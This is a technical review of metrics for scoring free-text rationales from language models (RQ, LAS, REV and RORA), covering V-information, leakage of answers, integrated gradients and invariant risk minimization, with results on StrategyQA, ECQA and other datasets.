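Human rationales had an RQ of 21.26 on version 1.0 of CoS-E and 7.77 on e-SNLI. Rationales from a T5 model that generated the answer and rationale together scored −6.21 on CoS-E and −0.86 on e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can result from either poor rationales or poor answers from the model that wrote them.

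Their figures suggest that poor answers were a large part of it. On version 1.0 of CoS-E, the evaluator was right 69.16% of the time from the question alone. An RQ of −6.21 means that it was right 62.95% of the time with the model's rationales, while the model's own accuracy was 64.84%. On version 1.11, the evaluator's accuracy with the rationales comes to 55.69%, and the model's own accuracy was 55.61%. One would expect these results if the rationales were leading the evaluator to whatever answer the model had given. If they always did so, RQ would equal the model's accuracy minus the evaluator's accuracy without rationales, and it would contain no information about the quality of the reasons.

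*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports a similar result, in which generated CoS-E rationales reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 43.9%. It suggests that LAS might be a better metric. But the equal weight LAS gives to leaking and non-leaking rationales would not remove the penalty for arguing for a wrong answer, because that penalty comes from the gold labels.

RQ is still a reasonable way to test whether rationales help people find the correct answer, and a persuasive case for a wrong answer should lower the score. But RQ is a poor measure of whether a rationale matches the answer it accompanies.

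### Training a model to help the simulator

Hase and colleagues also tried to improve explanations by training for simulatability directly. They trained a simulator alongside the explaining model and rewarded the explaining model when its explanation r made its answer ŷ easy to predict together with the question, but not without it. The quantity to increase was

α log p(ŷ | x, r) − (1 − α) log p(ŷ | r)

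where p is the simulator's probability for the model's answer and α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term penalises leakage. Without it, a model could do well just by repeating its answer.

The results were modest. For the model that explained its own CommonsenseQA answers, leakage fell from 85.58% to 75.21% and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. But only one of the four LAS changes tested with the more stable training method was statistically significant, an increase from −15.83 to −10.08 on e-SNLI. The other method, which used reinforcement learning, was unstable and lowered LAS to −9.15 for the same CommonsenseQA model.

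Even a large improvement would have been hard to interpret, because two models that train together can come to use words in ways that improve their performance but don't help people. Hase and colleagues mention this risk. An explanation optimised for one simulator would need to be tested at least with another simulator, and preferably with human readers.

### What the simulator's success shows about the model

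Hase and colleagues proposed LAS to test whether explanations support a model's actual behaviour. However, an explanation can help a simulator predict an answer without revealing what caused it. For example, a model that answers "yes" only because a question begins with "could" might still earn a positive score for accurate facts about horses if they helped the simulator predict "yes".

*FRAME* (2022) argues that the choice of simulator determines whether such a score measures faithfulness or plausibility, and that either interpretation requires fairly strong assumptions. Yeo and colleagues used LAS with a T5-Base simulator to score reasoning from the much larger Llama 2 70B. They claimed only that the score measured "utility", and they tested faithfulness separately, for example by inserting mistakes into the reasoning.

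Researchers have since switched to large language models as simulators. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations improved prediction overall for every model it tested, although they worsened it for some models on a dataset of moral dilemmas. More capable simulators can often do the task without an explanation, which makes it harder to measure how much the explanation helps.

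Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, showed simulators examples of a classifier's decisions with explanations, then asked them to predict its decisions on new texts without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts by design, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet a simulator that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, which means it matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations, including free-text rationales, changed its predictions little.

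Poché and colleagues then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the simulator could not solve the task directly. This gave explanations a new way to leak the answer. In that setting, an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for beat every other method they compared, although it contained no information about how the classifier decided. They recommend that any such comparison include a baseline of this kind and more cases where the explained model is wrong. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use reasoning, so larger ones might make better use of explanations, or might need them even less.

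## Measuring how much new information a rationale adds

LAS can give "The answer is yes" as much credit as a real reason. Chen and colleagues designed their metric, REV, to avoid this. REV measures how much more likely the label becomes when a model is given the rationale under evaluation in addition to a vacuous rationale, which already joins the question to the answer. Because REV uses probabilities, it can also detect when a model's confidence rises from fairly high to very high, which LAS would record as no change.

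### Information for a reader with limits

REV is based on V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). V stands for a chosen class of models, such as every model that fine-tuning T5 Large could produce. V-information is how much a text can reduce uncertainty about the label when only models in that class are used to predict it.

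To measure uncertainty on one item, take the probability p that a model gives to the true label and compute −log p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The V-entropy is the lowest average that any model in the class can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over models f in V, of the average of −log f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to label y after reading x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for models that get no text and can only learn how common each label is. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

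I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contained every possible function, this would be Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Shannon's measure assumes unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain a lot of Shannon information about the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code, but they are almost useless to an ordinary language model until somebody decrypts them. Decryption therefore increases V-information, although no processing can increase Shannon information.

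This matters for rationales because a question usually determines its answer. Each question in StrategyQA has one recorded label, so an unlimited reader could answer the question about Chuck Norris without help. Even a good rationale would add no Shannon information. But it can add V-information, much as a written proof helps a student who already knows the axioms. However, a rationale has no single amount of V-information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that the amount depends on the predictive model as well as on the text.

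A rationale should only get credit for what it adds to something the reader already has, and this requires a conditional version of the measure. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed one while studying what the layers of a language model record about words. The usual method was to measure the information in a layer, measure the information in a simpler baseline, and subtract. That penalises a layer for lacking what the baseline has. A layer that recorded only the unusual uses of words would score below a baseline that recorded the usual ones, even if the two together were much better than either. Hewitt and colleagues instead gave the baseline B to both models:

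I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

In ELMo, an older language model, this change raised the estimate for parts of speech in the second layer from 0.16 to 0.20 bits. Rationales need the same change, because a rationale such as "Horses are bigger than people" gives little information about any label by itself but might help a model that also has a sentence about Chuck Norris riding a horse.

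### How REV works

In REV, R is the rationale and B is the vacuous rationale, and Chen and colleagues first built an instance b of the latter for each item. For commonsense questions, a fine-tuned model merged the question and answer into a statement, turning "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and "refrigerator" into "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For e-SNLI, they used a template stating that the first sentence implies, contradicts or is not related to the second. Another model then paraphrased the result so that the evaluators could not simply learn the template.

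Next they fine-tuned two T5 Large models on gold labels and human rationales. One evaluator, g′, learned to produce the label from b alone. The other, g, learned to produce it from r and b together. Neither received the original question. The score for a rationale is

REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

where y is the label that the rationale accompanies, even if that label is wrong. The score for a whole set of rationales is the average. Suppose g′ gives the label a probability of 0.6 after reading b:

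| Rationale added to b | Probability of the label | REV |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a useful reason | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Adds nothing | 0.6 | 0 |
| Points to another answer | 0.3 | −0.69 |

The first score is log 0.9 − log 0.6, or log 1.5. Chen and colleagues take a positive score to mean that the rationale supports the label with new information, zero to mean that it adds no new information, and a negative score to mean that it doesn't support the label.

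Conditional V-information cannot be negative on average, because the best model in the class could always ignore the rationale. The value for a single item can be negative, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains for the version without a baseline. An average REV score can also fall below zero in practice, because evaluators are trained on limited data and may score rationales unlike those in their training set.

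REV has an upper limit but no lower limit. Since g cannot assign a probability above 1, REV cannot exceed −log g′[b](y), which is 0.51 in the example. In Chen and colleagues' appendix, a model answers "desk" to a question about where there is likely to be more than one desk drawer, but its rationale argues for "office". That rationale scores −4.75, enough to cancel about fifteen rationales that score 0.32, a typical value for the good ones in the same table.

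### What the scores look like

Chen and colleagues scored rationales from humans and from three fine-tuned T5 Large models. One model received the gold answer and explained it, one answered before explaining, and one explained before answering. In the QuaRTz dataset, which has two-option questions about how one quantity affects another, the "human rationale" is the statement of background knowledge supplied with each question.

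| Dataset | Human | Model given the gold answer | Answer first | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

If the logarithms are natural, an average of 0.794 means that the human ECQA rationales typically made the label about 2.2 times as likely as b alone did. CoS-E's lower score and the fact that a model outscored its human writers both fit the dataset's poor reputation. One CoS-E question asks what you might do plenty of when you get together with friends to watch a film. The answer is "have fun", and the human explanation, "when the working day is done", scored −0.27.

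They also tested whether a sentence could score well just by mentioning the answer. For 250 ECQA answers, they took sentences from a knowledge base that contained the answer but were unrelated to the question. These sentences had an average REV score of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human rationales. REV clearly separated the two groups on average, but not every pair. For a question about where to put a car near your house, the knowledge-base sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, and the human explanation scored 0.48.

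Replacing T5 Large with T5 Base, BART Large or GPT-2 Large changed the REV scores on ECQA but not how the four sources ranked. Readers can therefore compare REV scores from the same evaluators, but a score of 0.8 means little unless they know which evaluators produced it.

### Agreement with people

For 230 ECQA questions, Chen and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate a rationale from each of the four sources. Three workers first said whether the rationale justified the answer. If most said no, it scored −1. Otherwise, its score was the workers' average rating of how much information it added beyond the question and answer, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough). *RoRa* later used the same scale.

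The scale combines two judgements in one number, so averages can hide differences between systems. If half of a system's rationales scored 3 and the other half scored −1, its average would be 1, the same as for a system whose rationales all added "little" information. An empty restatement also scores only one point above a rationale that argues for something else.

People ranked the four sources in the same order as REV did: human rationales, then those from the model given the gold answer, then answer first, then rationale first. LAS and RQ reversed the last two. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for REV, because the metrics' rankings differ on just one pair of systems, whose REV scores are only 0.024 apart. Chen and colleagues had also trained the workers to recognise vacuous rationales, so the workers were applying REV's definition of new information. Agreement on individual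 rationales is a harder test, and when *RoRa* compared REV with ratings of single StrategyQA rationales, the correlation was only 0.05.

Another test used 250 rationales that GPT-3 had written for gold answers to commonsense questions. Chen and colleagues took a positive REV score to mean that the rationale supported its label, and this matched human judgments 80% of the time. They compared this with 35% for LAS and 23% for RQ, but those figures are the shares of rationales with a positive score on each metric, not rates of agreement with people.

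Most of the remaining rationales scored zero, 56% under LAS and 60% under RQ. A rationale can score zero even if it supports the label, because the model making the predictions may already have got the answer from the question alone. The comparison shows that REV gives a usable score for many rationales that the other metrics score as zero, but not that REV is more than twice as accurate. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the rationales people accepted. If they accepted four in five, a metric that was always positive would have done just as well.

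### The same score at different accuracies

Chen and colleagues also scored chains of thought from two large models from 2022, GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and LaMDA 137B. GPT-3 answered 77% of the commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were similar, at 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA. Within each model, the scores were also similar for right and wrong answers.

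So both models wrote text that supported whatever answer they gave. LaMDA's text supported its answers slightly better, even though those answers were wrong far more often. Chen and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why chain-of-thought prompting had barely improved accuracy on these questions. They recommend using REV alongside accuracy.

### How much the baseline leaves to explain

The vacuous rationale b makes REV resistant to restatement, but it also causes the metric's main problem, because it already contains the answer. *RoRa* objects that REV only works if b leaves some doubt about the label, and b can easily leave almost none. If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.95 after reading b, even a perfect rationale can score no more than 0.05.

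This could explain the low REV scores on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute them to the rationales, most of which follow stock patterns such as "A implies B" and offer no reasoning. That is true of many of them, but the task has only three labels, and "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" plainly corresponds to "entailment". Even an excellent rationale would have had little room to improve on it. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by reporting the uncertainty of g′ next to each REV score. If g′ had only 0.08 nats of uncertainty left on average, a score of 0.075 would be nearly the maximum.

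StrategyQA has the same problem, since "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" determines the answer to a yes/no question. *RoRa* reports an average of −0.038 for human rationales on that dataset.

The commonsense datasets leave more room for a rationale to add information because the evaluators don't receive the question or its answer options, and must infer which words in b were the answer. "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" could answer a question about where to keep mushrooms or one about what to keep in the refrigerator. A rationale can raise the probability of "refrigerator" just by making clear which question was asked.

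The QuaRTz scores suggest that this effect is large. Guessing between two known options gives an uncertainty of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Human rationales scored 1.39 on average, so g′ must have had at least that much uncertainty after reading a sentence that contained the answer. It did worse than guessing between the two options, presumably because its input didn't identify them. If so, some of the 1.39 reflects help in locating the answer, which a reader who could see the question wouldn't need.

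### Restating the question

If an evaluator has b but not the question, the question is useful information. Comparing "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" with the statement about the refrigerator shows which words the statement adds, and those words are the answer. *RoRa* tested this by submitting restated questions as rationales, which scored 0.436. The passage does not name the dataset, but it is part of a discussion of ECQA, where human rationales scored 0.284 with the same T5-Base evaluators. If both figures are for ECQA, restated questions scored much higher than human explanations of the answer.

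Some of Chen and colleagues' examples fit this account. For a question about watching a film with friends, a model repeated the question almost word for word and concluded that "you might do plenty of fun". This rationale scored 1.47, far above the zero expected for a vacuous one. But repetition doesn't always raise the score. For a question about where you would expect to find popcorn in a public place, the answer is "movie theater". The rationale "Popcorn can be found in a public place" scored −1.27, probably because it made "public place" look like the answer.

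*RoRa* objects that REV provides b but not the question, whereas a human judge always has the question and never has b. It considers letting g read the question along with the rationale, but then part of the score would come from the question. That part couldn't simply be subtracted, because a rationale's contribution depends on the text it is combined with.

Giving the question to both evaluators would remove the reward for repeating it, but the question and b together reveal the answer almost perfectly, so the rationale would have nothing left to add. This is a serious problem for any metric that uses a vacuous baseline. Rationales get credit for decoding the baseline when that is hard, and good rationales get no credit when it is easy. Dropping b and keeping only the question avoids this problem, but then "The answer is True" becomes a highly informative rationale again.

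Leaving out the question helps REV score rationales for right and wrong answers more evenly. A capable evaluator given the question would predict an answer from it, and a rationale for a wrong answer might not change that prediction. Without the question, the evaluator is less likely to favour the gold label.

Chen and colleagues constructed b in only one way and left the effect of other constructions to future work. A longer or vaguer vacuous sentence could change every score in their tables even if the rationales stayed the same.

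### Human rationales in the training data

REV doesn't compare a rationale with a gold one at test time, but g learned from human examples how to use rationales. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the metric therefore needs good human rationales. Many explanations in CoS-E have nothing to do with the question, so an evaluator trained on them could learn to give them little weight. Its low scores for CoS-E rationales would then reflect its training as well as the rationales themselves.

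A rationale's style could also affect its REV score. ECQA's writers often begin by defining the answer, as in "Monarchy is a form of government with the monarch at the head." An evaluator trained on thousands of such texts could learn that the first noun is usually the answer, and a rationale that made the same point in another order would lose that benefit. REV would then partly reward similarity to the gold rationales, though much less than BLEU does. However, chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA, which were not fine-tuned on ECQA's rationales, had a higher average score than the human rationales in the main ECQA test. The comparison is rough because the questions may have differed, but REV probably doesn't depend heavily on matching the human style.

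Training may not always be necessary. *CoME* (2026), a paper about agents that reason in stages before choosing an action, rewards a stage of reasoning for making the correct action easier to predict. A reward model with no special training reached 82.24% accuracy, compared with 84.68% for a trained one. That task has no vacuous baseline, so the result may not carry over to REV, but it suggests an evaluator could do without human rationales with a modest loss of accuracy.

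### False reasons and wrong answers

REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model's input to see whether REV scores would fall as the output got worse. One question asked what is likely to happen if you do housework all day. Without noise, the model correctly answered "get tired" and gave a rationale that barely went beyond repeating the question, which scored 1.36. With heavy noise, it wrongly answered "backache" and gave a rationale that falsely defined backache as being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line, which scored 1.33.

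A metric that evaluates rationales against the predicted label has to give positive scores to some rationales for wrong answers, but in this case the supporting claim is also false. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could penalise rationales for incorrect predictions. That would not address false reasons for correct answers, which need a separate fact check.

*Believing without Seeing* (2025) makes that separation for models that explain answers about images. GPT-4o lists the information in a rationale that differs in meaning from the hypothesis, and the rationale counts as informative if the list is not empty. Other components check whether the rationale fits common sense and the image. This method avoids training evaluators on human rationales, and a reader can inspect the list. But the informativeness test is cruder than REV, because it gives one irrelevant new fact the same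 result as a full explanation. For example, "Driveways are located in cars" would probably pass this test, so the common-sense check would have to reject it.

### Related measures from 2026

Recent work applies the same kind of calculation to the steps of a chain of thought. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) computes the log probability of the correct answer after each step and rewards a step only if it raises that value above its previous maximum. The method is meant to train models to reason more briefly, and it gives no reward to later steps that repeat earlier ones. But the calculation has no counterpart to b, so a step that simply stated the correct answer could receive as much reward as one that derived it.

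*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses conditional V-information to explain why a monitor, a model that checks another model's output, may do better with the chain of thought than with the output alone. As in the decryption example, writing out the reasoning can turn faint clues into a form the monitor can use, even if the chain contains less Shannon information overall. This is a good reason to keep a limited reader in the definition, since a rationale that only an unlimited reader could use would not help a monitor or a person.

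More new information may not always be better. *The Density of Thought* (2026) measures how much hard-to-predict content each reasoning step adds. This is novelty in the text itself, whereas REV measures information about the label. The paper finds that density is related to whether the reasoning is correct, but higher density can be a good or bad sign depending on how the model was trained.

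## Removing the effect of leaked answers

REV starts from a sentence that already contains the answer, so a good rationale may have little left to add. RORA, by Jiang and colleagues, instead starts from the question alone and trains its evaluator to ignore the parts of a rationale that give the answer away. "The answer is True" should then score close to zero, and adding it to a good rationale should barely change that rationale's score.

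They treat a rationale R as a leaking part R_L plus a remainder R_R. The ideal score is the V-information that the remainder provides about the label Y beyond the question X:

S(R) = I_V(R without R_L → Y | X)

Nobody can directly compute how useful a rationale would be without its leaked answer, because ordinary text doesn't mark which words leak it. Jiang and colleagues approximate this in three steps. They find the words that give the answer away, rewrite those words to suit each possible label, and train an evaluator to ignore the differences between the versions.

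### Finding the words

The first step is to train a small model to predict the label from the rationale alone. For StrategyQA, Jiang and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors and mostly ignores word order. It can learn that the word "True" goes with the label True, but it is unlikely to follow an argument. They chose a weak model because a stronger one might predict the label from real reasons in the rationale, which the procedure would then treat as leaks.

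They used integrated gradients to see which words the small model relied on. A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if one input changed slightly. Gradients can be misleading when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is not zero.

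Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a neutral baseline x′ and adding up the gradients along the straight line to the actual input x. For a model F, the credit that input i receives is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the credit is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the credits for all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). For text, the inputs are the numbers that represent each word, and the baseline can be all zeros.

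Other methods of dividing the credit could flag different words. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that reached 1, while another method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these results is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the proofs singling out integrated gradients all fix the type of method and the path in advance.

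Jiang and colleagues averaged each word's credit over the whole dataset and flagged every word whose average exceeded a threshold (0.01 in the main version of RORA). Whether a word counts as a leak therefore depends on how well it predicts labels across the dataset, not on what it contributes to a particular sentence.

### Rewriting them for each label

The second step adapts MiCE, a method for finding small edits that change a classifier's prediction. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) developed it in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. In one of their examples, a letter-writer promises to meet Ann "at the train station", and the classifier predicts that Ann will travel by train. When MiCE changes the phrase to "at your home on foot", the prediction becomes "on foot".

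MiCE hides the words in a text that matter most to the classifier, puts a label in front of the text, and trains T5 to restore the hidden words. T5 learns which words tend to go with which label, so it can later fill the gaps to suit a different label. On film reviews, Ross and colleagues could reverse every prediction by changing about 17% of the words when T5 was given labels during both training and editing. Without labels, the edits changed about 37% of the words.

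In RORA, T5 reads a label, the question and the rationale, but it can change only the flagged words in the rationale. It writes one version for every possible label. The horse rationale with the added leak might come out like this:

| Label given to T5 | End of the rewritten rationale | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | People can ride horses. The answer is True. | True |
| False | People can ride horses. The answer is False. | True |

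The recorded answer stays the same in both rows, so an evaluator that believed the last sentence would be wrong half the time.

MiCE keeps searching until the prediction changes, but RORA does not require the new text to support the new label, which Jiang and colleagues regard as an advantage. If the procedure flags a word that does not leak the label, T5 can usually predict that word from the question and the surrounding text and restore it. Only words that depend strongly on the label should differ between versions, so Jiang and colleagues can set a low threshold for flagging words.

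### Training an evaluator to ignore what changed

The last step uses invariant risk minimization (IRM). *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method with the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the classifier learns to recognise the landscape and fails on a cow standing on a beach.

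Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) divides the training data into environments where the misleading clue varies in strength. For example, cows might stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% from another. A classifier that relies on grass would need a slightly different rule for each country, while one that relies on the animal's shape could use the same rule in both. IRM looks for features for which the same rule is the best possible in every environment.

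This is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues also propose a practical version, IRMv1, which adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = the sum over environments e of Lᵉ(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w Lᵉ(w · Φ)‖², with w = 1

Lᵉ is the model's error in environment e, Φ is the model, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output. Since w is always 1, it doesn't change any predictions. But if being slightly more or less confident in some environment would reduce the model's error there, the gradient with respect to w is not zero, and this adds a penalty weighted by λ.

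"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on the task of separating handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Each digit was red or green, and the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour and got 17.1% of the test images right. IRM raised this to 66.9%, close to the 73.0% for a model given the digits in grey.

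In RORA, the environments are the rewritten versions of the rationales, and the leaked answer corresponds to the colour. The facts about horses are the same in all versions, so an evaluator that uses those facts can apply the same rule to all of them.

If T5 rewrote every leak correctly, ordinary training on all the versions would probably be enough, because each leaked answer would appear equally often with the right label and the wrong one. The penalty helps when the rewriting is imperfect. Suppose T5 fails to reverse one leak in five. Over both versions of every rationale, the leaked word would match the recorded answer 60% of the time, so an evaluator trained in the ordinary way would still make some use of it. The penalty discourages this because the word is more reliable in some versions than in others. It doesn't help with a type of leak that T5 never changes, because that leak is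 equally reliable in every version.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1 can miss the right features even on very simple problems, and that the method is extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) finds that IRM can often do no better than ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues' theory calls for many environments, although two were often enough in their experiments, and StrategyQA supplies only two because it has two labels. RORA therefore can't rely on IRM's theory and needs evidence that the training works on rationales.

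### Why masking the words fails

In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues tried the simpler method of covering the flagged words with blanks, but the blanks themselves could reveal the answer, and the models learned to use these clues. For example, English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, which changes the form of the main verb. In a story told in the past tense, "the king ___ ride" almost certainly means "did not ride", because the positive version would be "rode".

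The positions of the blanks can leak the label too. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) formally defines leakage for explanations that select parts of an input. A selection method leaks if knowing what it selected changes the probability of the label. Blanks that were more common in rationales for "no" would leak by this definition, even if nobody could guess the hidden words. Jiang and colleagues averaged the word credits over the whole dataset partly to avoid such patterns.

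Masking also fails if the masked rationales are used only as a second IRM environment alongside the originals. Jiang and colleagues show this with a toy example in which the leaked answer is always right when visible. When a mask hides it, reasons that fit the question make "True" 90% likely. The best strategy is therefore to use the leaked answer when it is visible and the reasons when it is masked. This rule is optimal in both environments, so IRM does not penalise it, and rationales that leak the answer still get better scores. The evaluator stops relying on the leaked answer only if it is also trained on versions in which that answer is wrong.

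Removing the name of an answer may not remove the leak. Poché and colleagues point out that hiding class names inside explanations would leave synonyms and descriptions that identify the class. For example, one explanation they tested described the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth".

### The score

The final score compares two T5-Base models. The baseline Θ learns to predict the label from the question alone. The evaluator Φ learns to predict it from the question and the rationale, using the rewritten versions and the IRM penalty with λ = 10. Both then predict the labels of test questions, and Φ reads the original rationales without any rewriting:

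RORA = the average of log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)

If the baseline gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and the rationale raises this to 0.62, the score is log(0.62/0.55), or about 0.12. If the baseline gives the right answer a probability of only 0.5, as in a random guess between two answers, the highest possible score is log(1/0.5), or about 0.69.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a version of their method without the detection, rewriting or penalty. On StrategyQA, it gave a score of 0.673 to rationales that only stated the answer ("The answer is True" or "The answer is False"). With a baseline probability of 0.5, this score means the evaluator typically gave the correct label a probability of about 0.98, so it was taking the label directly from the sentence. The full method gave the same sentences a score of 0.038, which would raise a probability of 0.5 to only 0.52.

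Here y is the dataset's recorded answer. When Jiang and colleagues evaluated rationales from language models, they gave each model this answer and asked it to explain it. This avoids penalising a rationale for supporting a model's own wrong answer, but it means their results don't show how RORA handles such rationales.

The evaluator also has to train on the kind of rationale it will score. Jiang and colleagues generated rationales for both the training and test questions, and they could reuse only the baseline when they switched to another source of rationales. RORA is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to checking a single chatbot explanation.

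### Four metrics on the same rationales

The table gives the StrategyQA scores for the four types of rationale from the horse example. All the metrics use T5-Base, but their scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Rationale | RORA | REV | RQ | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| Gold plus leak | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.406 | undefined |
| Vacuous | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.376 | 0.131 |
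| Bare answer | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.406 | undefined |

RORA is the only metric that ranks both rationales with real content above both empty ones. Adding the leak to the gold rationale changes its RORA score by 0.004 but almost triples its RQ score. The bare answer gets the same RQ score with or without the facts about horses, presumably because the evaluator was right every time with the answer alone. If so, the evaluator must have been right about 59% of the time from just the question, so the 50% baseline in the calculation above is approximate.

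Under RORA, empty rationales still score above zero, and the vacuous sentence scores over a third as much as the human rationale. Replacing the two T5-Base models with DeBERTaV3-large, a stronger text classifier, separates the human rationales from the empty ones much more cleanly. The score rises to 0.381 for human rationales and 0.348 for human rationales with a leak added, while it falls to 0.026 for vacuous sentences and 0.024 for bare answers. The human rationales are the same in both tests, so their roughly threefold increase in score comes from the stronger evaluator.

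On the commonsense questions, each with its own answer options, the differences between RORA and REV are smaller. Apart from CoS-E, the rationales in this table come from ECQA or are synthetic versions for the same questions:

| Rationale | RORA | REV | RQ | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1.30 | 0.284 | 0.425 | 0.365 |
| Gold plus leak | 1.33 | 0.271 | 0.432 | 0.373 |
| Vacuous | 0.325 | 0.013 | 0.402 | 0.425 |
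| Bare answer | 0.025 | −0.010 | 0.432 | 0.506 |
| CoS-E human rationale | 0.398 | 0.128 | 0.235 | 0.198 |

REV also scores the gold rationales well above the vacuous and bare-answer ones here. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to REV's evaluator not getting the answer options as input. They still prefer RORA because REV can give a rationale credit for restating the question. RORA avoids this because its evaluator already has the question as input.

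All four metrics give gold and gold plus leak similar scores on ECQA, so this comparison does little to show that RORA is robust there. The scores are probably similar because many ECQA rationales already state the answer, as the one about Rio de Janeiro and disco does, so repeating it adds no information. The scores for the vacuous rationales are more informative, and RORA does less well on them. A restatement of the question and answer scores 0.325, about four-fifths of the average score for human explanations in CoS-E. The poor quality of CoS-E may partly explain this, but some of the leak may also have survived the rewriting.

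### Agreement with people

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA against human ratings of rationales for 229 StrategyQA questions. Four models from 2022 and 2023 each wrote a rationale for every question, and three crowd workers rated each rationale on the scale from −1 to 3 that Chen and colleagues had used for REV.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
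| RORA | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| RORA, stripped down | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |

RORA ranks the models in the same order as people do, but so do RQ and the stripped-down version of RORA, neither of which corrects for leakage. REV gives its highest score to the model that people rated lowest.

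For individual rationales, RORA's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV's. This is a clear improvement, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. Jiang and colleagues report this correlation only for RORA and REV. The correlation for the stripped-down version would have been more useful, because it would show how much of the improvement comes from removing leaks and how much from replacing REV's baseline with the question.

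Because the raters were told to ignore factual truth, high agreement with their ratings would show that RORA measures support and new information, not that it identifies rationales people would accept as correct. GPT-4's rationales scored more than twice as high as the human-written facts, possibly because GPT-4 spelled out steps that the facts leave implicit. Neither RORA nor the ratings would show whether GPT-4 had invented some of those steps.

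### The threshold and the penalty

Using the DeBERTa version of RORA, Jiang and colleagues varied the two settings that control how strongly it suppresses leaks. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 flagged more words and reduced the score of the vacuous rationales to about zero. Gold rationales with a leak added scored higher than the gold rationales alone at 0.1, but slightly lower at 0.01.

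Raising λ from 1 to 20 brought the scores of gold and gold plus leak together, which suggests that the penalty has an effect beyond that of the rewriting. When λ was above 100, the evaluator began to ignore useful content as well, and all scores fell towards zero. The ranking of the four language models stayed the same over a wide range of both settings.

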